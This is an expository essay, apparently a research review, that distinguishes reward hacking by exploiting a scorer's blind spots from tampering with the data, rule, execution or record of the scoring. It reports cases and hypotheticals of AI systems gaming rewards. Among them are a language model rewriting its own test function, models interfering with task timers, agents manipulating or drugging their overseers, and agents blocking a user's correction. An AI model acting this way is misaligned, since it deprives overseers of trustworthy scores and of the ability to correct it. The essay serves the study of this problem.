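# Exploiting inputs a metric misjudges versus tampering with how the metric is computed

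## How a score is computed and where it can go wrong

An optimizer is a procedure that searches for outputs with a high score. The outputs may be computer programs, ways for a robot to walk, moves in a game or answers to a question. A scorer, which can be a program, a trained model or a person, takes an output and returns a number. The quantity it reports is the metric. Evolutionary search works this way, and so does much of the training behind game-playing agents and large language models. In all of them, an output can get a high score it does not deserve, either because the scorer misjudges it or because the optimizer or the output has interfered with the scoring.

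People use a metric because they cannot compute the thing they care about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a designer who wants a clean office and notices that a robot that cleans a lot also uses a lot of bleach. If the designer rewards the robot for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A measure that tracks the goal for ordinary outputs may not track it for the unusual ones that strong optimization finds.

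Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put this in symbols. They write r\*(x, y) for the true worth of output y on task x and r̃(x, y) for the score it receives, and define the proxy gap as

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y).

If quality and score are both measured from 0 to 1, a worthless output with a perfect score has a gap (quality minus score) of −1. The gap is the same whether a working scorer misjudged the output or the output altered the scorer. Telling these cases apart requires tracing the steps between the output and the recorded score.

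### The scoring chain

Suppose an engineer sets up a computer search for a program that sorts lists of numbers. The search generates candidate programs. A script runs each candidate on twenty test lists, compares what it prints with a stored answer file, calculates the percentage of lists that match, and writes the result to a file. The search then uses that file to choose what to try next.

Computing the score involves five parts. The output is the candidate program. The data are what the script reads to judge it, mainly the answer file. The scoring rule is the script's instructions for comparing and counting. Execution is the running of those instructions in the computer's memory, and the record is the number in the results file. The last two are easy to overlook because people tend to think of a score as abstract. But as Amodei and colleagues point out, even the score of a board game has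 to come from a physical device, such as a sensor or a set of transistors.

A worthless or half-working candidate can get 100 percent at any of the five.

| Link | What should happen | How a bad candidate gets 100 | The scorer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The candidate sorts any list | No test list has more than five numbers, and the candidate sorts only the first five entries | unchanged |
| Data read | The answer file holds the sorted lists | The candidate empties the answer file and prints nothing, so blank matches blank | changed |
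| Scoring rule | The script counts a match only when two lists agree | The candidate edits the script so that every comparison counts as a match | changed |
| Execution | The computer carries out the script as written | The candidate runs in the same process as the script and swaps the equality check in memory, leaving the file on disk intact | changed |
| Record | The results file holds the number that the script computed | The candidate leaves a background process running, which later overwrites the number with 100 | changed |

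The five-number sorter is an input exploit, meaning an output that an unchanged scorer rates far higher than it deserves. Every part of the chain worked as the engineer built it, and her mistake was choosing short test lists. The other four candidates tamper with the data, the rule, the execution or the record, so the 100 no longer comes from the computation she intended.

She could check which kind she has by running a suspect candidate on a locked machine with fresh copies of the script and the answer file. There, the candidate runs in its own process and can't write to any file. The five-number sorter still scores 100 under these conditions, while the other four drop to the scores they get from sorting alone.

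*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model had write access to the code that tested its answers. During training, the model rewrote the test function, replacing its checks with print statements that could not fail. This matches the table's scoring-rule row almost exactly. The paper acknowledges that the write access was there to make the behaviour easy to observe, that production coding systems do not normally grant it, and that restricting permissions would usually be the simpler fix. The same caution applies to the sorting example, where most of the tampering depends on the candidate being able to write to files it has no need to change. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, cites reports by the evaluation group METR of frontier models that interfered with the timer in tasks resembling research engineering.

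The chain also applies to a human scorer, where the data are what the person sees, the rule is the person's judgement, and the record may be a button press. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe a hypothetical failure at each step. One agent slips stories about its good works into its supervisor's news feed. Another gives the supervisor a drug that makes people approve of anything. A robot with a reward button on its head finds that it can press the button by banging its head against a wall.

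### What the optimizer has to go on

Optimizers differ in how much information about the scorer they use when they choose what to try.

At the low end is random change followed by selection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual evolutionary algorithm, which copies a data structure, alters some of its elements at random, and breeds from the copies that do best on a fitness function, the field's name for a metric. For a walking robot, the fitness function might be the distance it covers before it falls. In the sorting example, the search might hold a hundred programs, delete or swap random lines in each, run the script, keep the best twenty and start again. The search receives only one number per candidate, after the candidate has been made, and the step that makes the changes uses no information about the script or the answer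 file.

Blind variation means generating candidates by random change, with no model of how they will score, and keeping those that score well. The phrase comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who in 1960 described creative thought as "blind variation and selective retention". *The structure of creative cognition in the human brain* summarises his account, which requires a way to introduce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve those selected.

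In Campbell's tradition, "blind" is broader than "random". *From Something Old to Something New* uses "blind" for variation that is not guided by its likelihood of success, so a search through every possible program in alphabetical order would be blind even though it involves no chance. Campbell's successor Dean Keith Simonton quantified blindness. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022) uses a number v for how much a person knows in advance about how useful an idea will be. It runs from 0 for ignorance, through about 0.5 for an educated guess, to 1 for full expertise, and the closer v is to 0, the blinder the variation.

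Simonton's scale was made for human creators, but it also applies to optimizers if the score replaces usefulness. It doesn't capture whether an optimizer has information about how the scorer computes scores, which an optimizer can lack even if it predicts them quite well. For example, a search that has picked up a tendency for short programs to score better is no longer fully blind, but nothing in it represents an answer file.

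Much of reinforcement learning falls in this middle region. A reinforcement-learning agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. Evolutionary search judges each policy as a whole, whereas reinforcement learning, as the textbook chapter *Evolutionary Algorithms* explains, updates after every action and so learns about the parts of a policy separately. This information is more detailed, but it is still about which actions bring reward.

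How much an agent learns about its scorer depends on the kind of agent. Everitt and Hutter distinguish model-free agents, which learn only an estimate of the reward to expect from each action in a given situation, from model-based agents, which build an explicit model of their surroundings and plan with it. They admit that the distinction is blurry, since a good enough set of estimates may contain a model implicitly. But an explicit model can come to include the process that determines the reward. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a program that looks after a computer system notices that a variable in memory tracks its reward almost perfectly. It finds that it can push its reward far beyond the normal range by changing the variable, and then encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it again. Noticing the correlation was enough to start this, and the program did not have to understand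 the code that computed its reward.

An informed optimizer chooses what to try using a model of how the scorer computes the score. For example, a language-model agent with the sorting task and access to the folder could open the script, see where the answer file is and how short the test lists are, and work out what would produce a 100 before running anything. Information about the scorer helps with both input exploits and tampering, but an informed optimizer may do neither and write a good sorting program instead.

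Informed optimizers also differ in how specifically they reason about the evaluator. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) rates from 0 to 5 how far a language model's written reasoning on a coding task predicts what its evaluator will accept. Reasoning that never mentions the evaluator or the tests scores 0, an explicit prediction of the test result scores 3, and a detailed prediction based on how that particular evaluator works scores 5. In one environment, visible hacking appeared only once the model also showed measurable signs of modelling its evaluator. This is consistent with the modelling coming first, though something in the training could also have caused both.

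So the sorting search could sit almost anywhere on this range, and the engineer could move it along in steps without it ever becoming a different kind of search. The engineer could start with random edits, then favour the kinds of edit that had improved the score before, then have a language model propose edits but show it only the scores, and then let it read the script.

### Where the terms come from

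The oldest term is "wireheading", which Everitt and Hutter trace to experiments in 1954 that produced "reward" directly through an electrode in the pleasure centre of a rat's brain. Writers on AI borrowed the word for an agent that takes control of its own reward signal, and have used it loosely since.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues made "reward hacking" the umbrella term for any easy solution that formally maximises the objective but defeats the designer's intent. They described it as a generalisation of wireheading. Their examples span the whole scoring process, but the paper doesn't sort them by where the failure occurs. One agent exploits a buffer overflow (a memory bug) in its reward function, a cleaning robot closes its eyes so that it sees no mess, and another robot makes messes so that it can clean them up. The causes they list include Goodhart's law and the reward's physical implementation,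 which an agent might alter.

"Reward gaming" was at first nearly as broad. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) used it for two small test environments. In one, a boat collects points by moving back and forth over a single marker instead of racing round the track. In the other, an agent meant to water tomatoes puts a bucket over its head so that every tomato looks watered. The bucket alters the observations that determine the reward, so a later writer might well have called this tampering.

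The distinction dates from 2018, when Everitt and Hutter diagrammed everything that influences an agent's reward and asked two questions about each component: could it be misspecified or misled, and could the agent's actions modify it? They called these faults "misspecification" and "corruption". Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, introduced the names that lasted. They divided reward hacking into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function, and reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. The parts they listed as open to interference match the chain fairly well: the human feedback and the observations (data), the code (scoring rule) and the machine register that holds the reward (record). They separated the two problems because a more accurate reward model helps against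 gaming, while tampering calls for more secure software and hardware. They also thought the known examples of tampering were somewhat contrived.

Papers still differ on whether to group gaming with tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which superseded Everitt and Hutter's report, explicitly excludes gaming. *Specification gaming* (2020), by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, treats tampering as one of the challenges in solving specification gaming. Wang and colleagues (2026) sort reward hacking into four levels, from padding answers with features that the scorer happens to reward up to rewriting the tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of tests for language models that use software tools, uses a single broad definition: getting a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation process. A count of hacks based on that definition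 could group the five-number sorter with the candidate that edits the script.

Input exploits and tampering need to be recorded separately to compare which optimizers produce each. Amodei and colleagues suspected in 2016 that an agent might have to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward function in a dangerous way. The asymmetry claim is narrower than that, and says only that blind variation mostly finds input exploits, while an informed optimizer can also aim directly at tampering.

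## Outputs that a fixed scorer rates too highly

The candidate that sorted only five numbers got 100 percent from a script that worked just as the engineer wrote it. To define such cases in general, let f(x) be the score that the scorer gives to output x, and let V(x) be what x is really worth to the people running the search, which they cannot compute. An input exploit is an output x with a high f(x) and a low V(x), where scoring x leaves f as it was. Given a cut-off a for a high score and a cut-off b for a low value, the input exploits form a set:

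E = {x : f(x) ≥ a and V(x) ≤ b}.

The cut-offs are a judgement call, but whichever ones are used, the engineer fixed the set E when she chose short test lists. This happened before the search began, so the search can only find members of E, not add them.

A scorer's errors do harm only when they rank bad outputs above good ones. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a harmless case in which a scorer adds the same constant to every true value. All its scores are wrong, but the order is right, so picking the highest score still picks the best output.

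### How selection collects them

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the sorting search generates 10,000 programs. Ten of them sort any list, 100 are exploits that sort only the first five entries, and the rest fail most of the tests. Exploits are then 1 percent of the candidates. If the search keeps every program that scored 100, it keeps 110 programs, and 91 percent of them are exploits. If the next round consists of altered copies of these survivors, most of the new programs will descend from ones that can't sort a list of six. Wahi points out that keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to make a rare error common, even if the optimizer doesn't represent the scorer's weakness at all.

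Drawing more candidates can make this worse. Suppose one candidate in 100 is an exploit that outscores everything else. A search that draws 100 candidates and keeps the best has a 63 percent chance of ending up with an exploit, and with 500 candidates the chance is over 99 percent. This is a form of the winner's curse, in which the top-scoring candidate is more likely than the others to have been scored too highly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) produced the effect deliberately by changing the scores at the very top of a scorer's range so that better responses got lower scores. The more responses the selection step had to choose from, the more likely the error was to affect its choice.

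Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, measured this on a simulated robot arm doing household tasks. At each decision, a fixed policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, a verifier simulated each one and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The researchers introduced errors only into the verifier, for instance by adding random noise of about 10 centimetres to the object positions it predicted, then rescored the chosen movements with an accurate simulator. In one analysis, the robot could choose only movements that the noisy verifier predicted to be safe. With 5 candidates per decision, it picked an unsafe movement in 95 decisions. With 75 candidates from the same policy, at the same saved moments, it did so in 161.

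In this experiment, selection on a faulty score was still better than no selection. Across all 60 task settings and three kinds of verifier error, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the share of episodes that the robot completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 percent. An accurate verifier raised it to 49.8 percent. The faulty verifiers achieved about half of the accurate verifier's gain in safe completion, but only about a fifth of its reduction in safety violations. The steep declines that Khattar and colleagues report come from particular tasks, which they chose because the effect was strong there.

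### A missing criterion

The simplest way for a scorer to misjudge an output is to leave out something that matters. In the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners, most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but players earn points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a reinforcement-learning agent on the game's score, which they had assumed would reflect finishing the race.

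The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It steered in a large circle and timed its laps to hit each target just as it came back. Although the boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average about 20 percent more than human players. According to OpenAI, no boat could have matched that score by completing the course normally. Every point was legitimate under the game's rules, which awarded none for finishing the course.

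Krakovna and colleagues class the points for hitting targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour scores highest, unless they have a particular form called potential-based. Roughly, a potential-based reward adds points for moving forward and subtracts the same number for moving backward, so a closed loop earns nothing. The CoastRunners targets gave points again on every lap, so they did not have this form.

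The boat's exploit depended on the course as well as the scoring rule. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the boat would have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had lacked a lagoon. They also describe a team of agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some of those units had shields that grew back, and the agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again. Under the same reward, waiting would have earned nothing extra against enemies without such shields.

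Designers can easily leave a criterion out of a metric, even for a simple task. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

### A learned model far from its training data

Some scorers are neural networks trained on examples, and they can be badly wrong about outputs unlike those examples. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which researchers trained a reward model, froze it and then trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's estimate of the agent's performance kept rising while the actual game score fell sharply.

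Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, ran into the same problem with a learned simulator. In their task, taken from the video game Doom, an agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a neural network on them to predict what would happen next, including whether the agent would die. They then trained the agent's controller entirely in the network's simulation of the game. Here f is survival time in the learned model and V is survival time in the real game. Unusually, the researchers could measure V.

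The controller had only 1,088 adjustable numbers. An evolution strategy tuned them by trying random variations and shifting towards those that survived longer. In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some episodes. When a fireball did start to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. Random play had presumably included few such movements, so the network had little data for predicting their effects.

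A setting called temperature controlled how much randomness the network used in its predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of several temperatures and then tested each one in the real game. The figures after ± show the spread between episodes.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
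| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

The largest gap, at a temperature of 0.10, comes from a fault in the simulation rather than a trick discovered by the search. The simulated monsters never fire, whatever the agent does. Almost any controller gets a near-perfect score, so the evolution strategy had no basis for choosing among them, and the resulting controller did slightly worse than random play in the real game. The same fault may explain part of the gap at 0.50. At higher temperatures the monsters do fire, less predictably than in the real game, and tricks that depend on the network reacting in one exact way stop working reliably. The controller trained at 1.15 scored higher in the real game than in the simulation. At 1.30 the simulated game was so hard that the controller learned less.

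The controller could also read all of the network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This probably made the exploits easier to find. But the controller could affect that state only by choosing moves in the game, and the network's learned parameters stayed the same. The vanishing fireballs are therefore an input exploit, in which the moves led an unaltered scorer to produce wrong results.

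### A judge with a limited view

A scorer can also have a sensible rule but too little information to apply it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a training method that replaces a hand-written reward with a person's judgement. The person watches two short video clips of the agent and picks the one that looks closer to the goal. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the model's predictions while the person continues to compare clips.

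In one task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand appeared to be holding the object. The person judging saw the scene from a single angle, where a hand around the object looked much the same as a hand in front of it. No rule for judging the picture could have reliably told them apart. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

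The reward model in this experiment kept changing as new comparisons arrived, but only in the way its designers had planned. The hand did not interfere with the camera, the person or the training process, so the scorer can still be treated as fixed. The repair fits that reading, since the researchers gave the judge more information and did not have to protect anything from interference.

### Why trial and error finds them

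Blind variation can find an exploit only if random changes produce it fairly often or produce intermediate steps that already score a little better. Input exploits often meet both conditions.

A fixed scorer often rates many outputs too highly because, if it lacks a criterion, it doesn't penalize any of the ways to fail it. A boat has to follow the course to finish a race, but if it is scored on collecting targets that reappear, it can circle on many different loops instead. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" for evolution than achieving the intended result. Simulated creatures meant to move fast, for example, evolved to be tall and fall over.

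Partial exploits also tend to raise the score. A boat that wanders into the lagoon gets points for hitting one target, more for turning and hitting it again, and still more with better timing. In the Doom task, every fireball that fizzled out added to the survival time. A little extra height gives a falling creature a little extra speed. Selection favors each of these changes because it raises the score, so the full exploit can develop without foresight.

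Designers can't easily remove these gradual rewards, because agents also need them to learn the intended task. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a dungeon game that players win by retrieving an amulet from the bottom and carrying it back to the surface. Agents win so rarely that they would learn nothing if rewarded only for winning, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which also counts killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents earned their points by staying near the top of the dungeon and killing monsters over and over.

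Some input exploits are much harder to find. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one misses, leaving the weaker algorithm closer to what the designer wanted. A metric that works well under a simple search may still fail under a stronger one.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can be sure that a proxy, meaning an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, contains no such traps. They write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect to collect. Two reward functions, with totals J₁ and J₂, are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

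J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the true reward and J₂ the proxy, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The definition depends only on whether the two rewards ever rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, so it needs no cut-offs for "high" and "low".

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The worse plan gets the higher proxy reward, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair. If the proxy instead gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. The plan with the higher proxy reward then includes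 at least one more of the rewarded rooms, and the kitchen can add at most 1 to the other plan's true reward, so the other plan can equal it in true reward but not exceed it.

That safety can disappear if the robot is also allowed to choose at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5, while a policy that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. The proxy again ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the set of policies contains some policy together with all small variations of it, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The problem remains even if only nearly optimal policies are considered. For a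 finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist, apart from some degenerate cases.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the result to learned simulators of the kind that Ha and Schmidhuber used. On the same large sets of policies, a simulator that doesn't rank policies exactly as reality does will rank some pair in the opposite order, unless either the simulator or reality ranks all the policies equally. The paper also shows that a short planning horizon limits the size of these reversals. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the simulator's predicted probabilities for the next step are off by at most δ, and the effective planning horizon is shorter than √(ε/δ) steps, then no policy can beat another by more than ε in the simulator and lose to it by more than ε in reality. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this guarantee holds for horizons shorter than 10 steps.

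A hackable proxy may still be fine to use, because unhackability is a very demanding standard. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement for an unhackable proxy clearly too restrictive, and argues that a definition of reward hacking should say how low the true reward must fall before it counts. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing a proxy is hackable isn't enough to predict whether the trained policy will do well or badly. Skalse and colleagues largely agree, writing that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward, however unlikely a search is to find them.

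The definition also assumes that a single rule determines every policy's proxy reward and that no policy can alter this rule, so it doesn't naturally cover the candidate program that edits the scoring script. Skalse and colleagues nevertheless regard tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They call the line between gaming and tampering "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle penalise all tampering if the state of the environment included its effects. In the sorting search, the environment would then include the script, the answer file and the results file, and the proxy would be whatever number ends up in the results file. The definition would then cover the candidate that edits the script but, like the proxy gap, couldn't distinguish it from the five-number sorter.

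## Changing the scorer, its data or its execution

To tell those two candidates apart, we also need to know which part of the world is the scorer and how the designer expects the agent to behave towards it. The 2021 revision of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, adds both to the usual mathematical description of reinforcement learning.

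In the usual description, the reward function stands outside the world and no action can reach it. The revision puts it inside. The reward at time t is

Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is a parameter that fixes the scoring rule in force at that moment, the "implemented" reward function. The designer had a parameter Θ\* in mind, and the reward she intended is R(Sₜ; Θ\*). In the sorting search, Θₜ would be the text of the script as it now stands on disk, and Θ\* the script that the engineer meant to write. A bug can make the two differ from the start. Θₜ can also change from one step to the next, and the agent's actions are among the things that can change it.

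Some of these changes are harmless or welcome. An engineer who repairs her script changes Θₜ, and so does a disk error. The original 2019 version of the paper separates corrections, accidents and tampering by what started the change. The revision adds "intended conditions", which describe how the agent is supposed to act around its scorer. Formally, they are a set of permitted combinations of state and action. An agent tampers with the rule when it influences which rule is in force by stepping outside that set. For the sorting search, the condition might be that a candidate writes only to its own output.

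The paper acknowledges that, as a result, a list of states, actions and rewards isn't enough to determine whether tampering took place. Someone first has to label part of the world as the scorer and state the conditions. Two engineers who disagree about what a candidate may touch could therefore disagree about whether it tampered, even if they agree on everything it did.

### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's worked example is a small grid that contains an agent, a user, one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The agent can push the objects around. At each time step it receives

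Rₜ = Θ(diamond) × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ(rock) × (rocks in the goal area).

The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, so she intends +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock, but the grid mistakenly starts with these parameters swapped. If the agent passes over the user's tile, the user sets both to their intended values. Two other tiles hold the parameters, and stepping on one flips its value between +1 and −1. The agent is meant not to walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles.

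If the goal area has room for all three objects, the best arrangement under each version of the rule gives the following rewards per time step.

| Rule in force | Rock | Diamond | Best contents of the goal area | Reward received | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | +1 | −1 | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Corrected by the user | −1 | +1 | One diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Altered by the agent | +1 | +1 | Two rocks and one diamond | 3 | −1 |

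The correction is the best outcome for the designer but the worst for an agent that maximises the reward it receives. According to the paper, a standard optimal agent makes both values +1 and then collects everything. It can reach that setting from the starting position with one visit to the diamond's parameter tile, as long as it then avoids the user.

The designer ends up slightly better off under the altered rule (−1) than under the faulty rule that the agent found (−2). Whether an agent tampered depends on how the score came about and doesn't show how much damage followed.

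Tampering includes blocking a correction as well as making a change. If an agent leaves both tiles alone but takes a longer route around the user, it alters nothing in the grid. The paper still counts this as a breach of the intended conditions, because the detour keeps in place a faulty rule that the user would have repaired.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report an experiment on a variant of this grid in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. As in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, the rules are written in words on the grid that can be pushed around. Diamonds earned the reward at first, but there were more rocks than diamonds. A standard reinforcement-learning agent quickly learned to get more reward by pushing the reward word to change the rule and then collecting rocks. It earned more reward than an agent that judged its plans by the rule currently in force, but was much worse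 at collecting diamonds. The rule was within a few moves of the agent, where ordinary exploration would eventually find it, so the result is little evidence about scorers that are harder to reach.

### Reading a causal diagram

To find out where tampering could pay, the paper draws causal influence diagrams. Each diagram has nodes for the agent's actions, for its rewards and for everything else that matters, and an arrow from one node to another means that the one influences the other. In the rocks-and-diamonds diagram, two kinds of path lead from the agent's action to its next reward:

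A₁ → S₂ → R₂ (the agent moves objects, and the rule scores the result)

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ (the agent changes the rule, and the new rule gives a different score)

An agent can change the scorer only if the scorer is downstream of its actions, and the change can affect the reward only if the scorer is upstream of the reward. Changing the scorer can therefore be an instrumental goal, pursued as a means to more reward, only if the scorer lies on a path from an action to a reward.

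Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, give an example of pointless tampering. In one of their diagrams, the agent can interfere with its own observations, but it has no reason to falsify them because its reward depends directly on the state of the world. They then add an arrow from observations to reward, since a real scorer has to work from some observation of the world, and this gives the agent a reason to falsify its observations.

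Actions that affect reward through the agent's own later choices need separate treatment. A robot that switches on a lamp changes what its camera picks up and may earn more reward, but only because it can now see where the diamonds are. The 2019 version of the reward-tampering paper classes this as an incentive to get better information and doesn't count it as tampering.

A path in the diagram shows only that an agent could have tampering as an instrumental goal, and the paper claims only that a standard agent "may" have one. The diagram contains no numbers, so it can't show whether tampering earns more reward than doing the task. For example, if the rule already gives every state the maximum reward, the path is still there but the agent gains nothing by tampering. The 2019 version adds that real behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the training data and even the random seed.

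The analysis also assumes that the agent understands the general structure of its environment, and the paper argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent eventually will. A blind search has no such understanding. For the sorting search, a path from candidate to script to score means that a candidate that edits the script would score well if one turned up, but the path can't be used to predict how often random edits will produce one.

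### False data for an honest rule

An agent can tamper with the data the rule uses without changing the rule itself. The revised paper models this by giving observations their own parameter, Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ), which describes how task-relevant features appear in the data. Some variation in this relationship is normal. For example, a robot that turns its head gets a different picture of the same room. The agent tampers with the data when it pushes the relationship outside the range the designer intended.

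The paper's hypothetical cases include a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Another version of the diamond grid contains one real diamond, and its scorer counts the diamonds in the agent's four-tile view of the goal area. Each visit to a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens, and the fakes follow the agent. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four tiles with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

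A changed rule is easier to detect than a changed view because, as the paper points out, anyone can query a rule with any input. The engineer could run her script on a few stored answers with known scores and see at once whether it still marks them correctly. To test a camera the same way, she would have to physically arrange the room.

Ring and Orseau describe the extreme case in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Everything the agent observes passes through a "delusion box", whose program the agent can rewrite. At first the box leaves observations unchanged. Since the reward is part of the observation, a reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to set the reward to 1, the highest possible value, at every step.

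Whether it does so depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to this and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p, because it yields 1 if the box is there. Leaving the box alone is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1, on the generous assumption that a world without a box would give full reward. Using the box is better once

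p > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is 67 percent sure, and one that expects 0.9 by the time it is 91 percent sure.

Ring and Orseau consider three other agents. One tries to reach a goal defined by its observations, and another tries to predict its observations correctly. Both use the box, since the first can program it to show the goal reached and the second can program it to produce a sequence that is trivial to predict. The third tries to learn as much as possible about the world. It doesn't consistently use the box, because it learns nothing from the output of a program it wrote.

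These are idealised agents with more computing power than any real machine could have. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes the arguments as falling short of complete proofs. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has already explored enough to make p as high as the argument needs, so their result concerns what an agent does once it knows about such a box.

An agent that fakes its data can lose information it needs. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their view of the world and so blind themselves, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite the reward and keep the rest of the observation. According to the revised reward-tampering paper, an agent that shares a camera with its scorer may likewise need the true picture to get anything done, but an agent loses nothing by covering a camera that only the scorer uses.

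### Feedback that trains the scorer

A reward model that learns from people, like the one OpenAI trained on comparisons of video clips, also depends on their answers, which determine the later scoring rule. Continuing to collect answers is a good remedy for input exploits, since the user can mark down a bad strategy once the agent has found it. But it also gives the agent a chance to influence those answers. The 2019 version of the reward-tampering paper suggests that an agent could stop the user from giving feedback, or manipulate the user into giving feedback that raises its reward.

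An appendix to that version gives a numerical example. The user wants diamonds, and an expert has already told the agent so. The agent has two actions left. An attempt to find a diamond succeeds 25 percent of the time, and an attempt to collect a rock always succeeds. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it collects the object named in the latest feedback. It can also use an action to ask a fool, who always answers "rock".

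Two attempts at diamonds give an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Asking the fool and then collecting a rock gives 0 + 1 = 1, so a standard agent asks the fool. The agent changes what earns reward by choosing whom to ask, even though the rule that the latest feedback counts stays the same and nobody lies.

A causal path isn't enough to predict tampering. If diamonds turned up 60 percent of the time, two honest attempts would be worth 1.2 and the agent would ignore the fool, although the diagram would be the same. Having more time makes asking the fool more worthwhile, because the agent has to ask only once. With ten actions instead of two, asking the fool is worth 9, and honest collecting is worth more only if diamonds turn up more than 90 percent of the time.

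### The recorded result

The last step in scoring is passing the number to the optimizer. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the reward that a judge gives, ř, from the reward that the agent receives, r = d(ř), where the function d represents any change to the reward on the way. Normally d changes nothing. In the paper's example, a chess judge gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. If the agent has modified its reward sensor to always report 1, d turns every reward into 1, so the agent receives 1 even when it loses.

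The judge in this case watched a real game and reached the right verdict, so inspecting the judge would reveal nothing wrong. To detect the tampering, someone would have to compare the verdict with the number received. That comparison would miss an agent that had altered the judge's rule, because the number received would still match the verdict.

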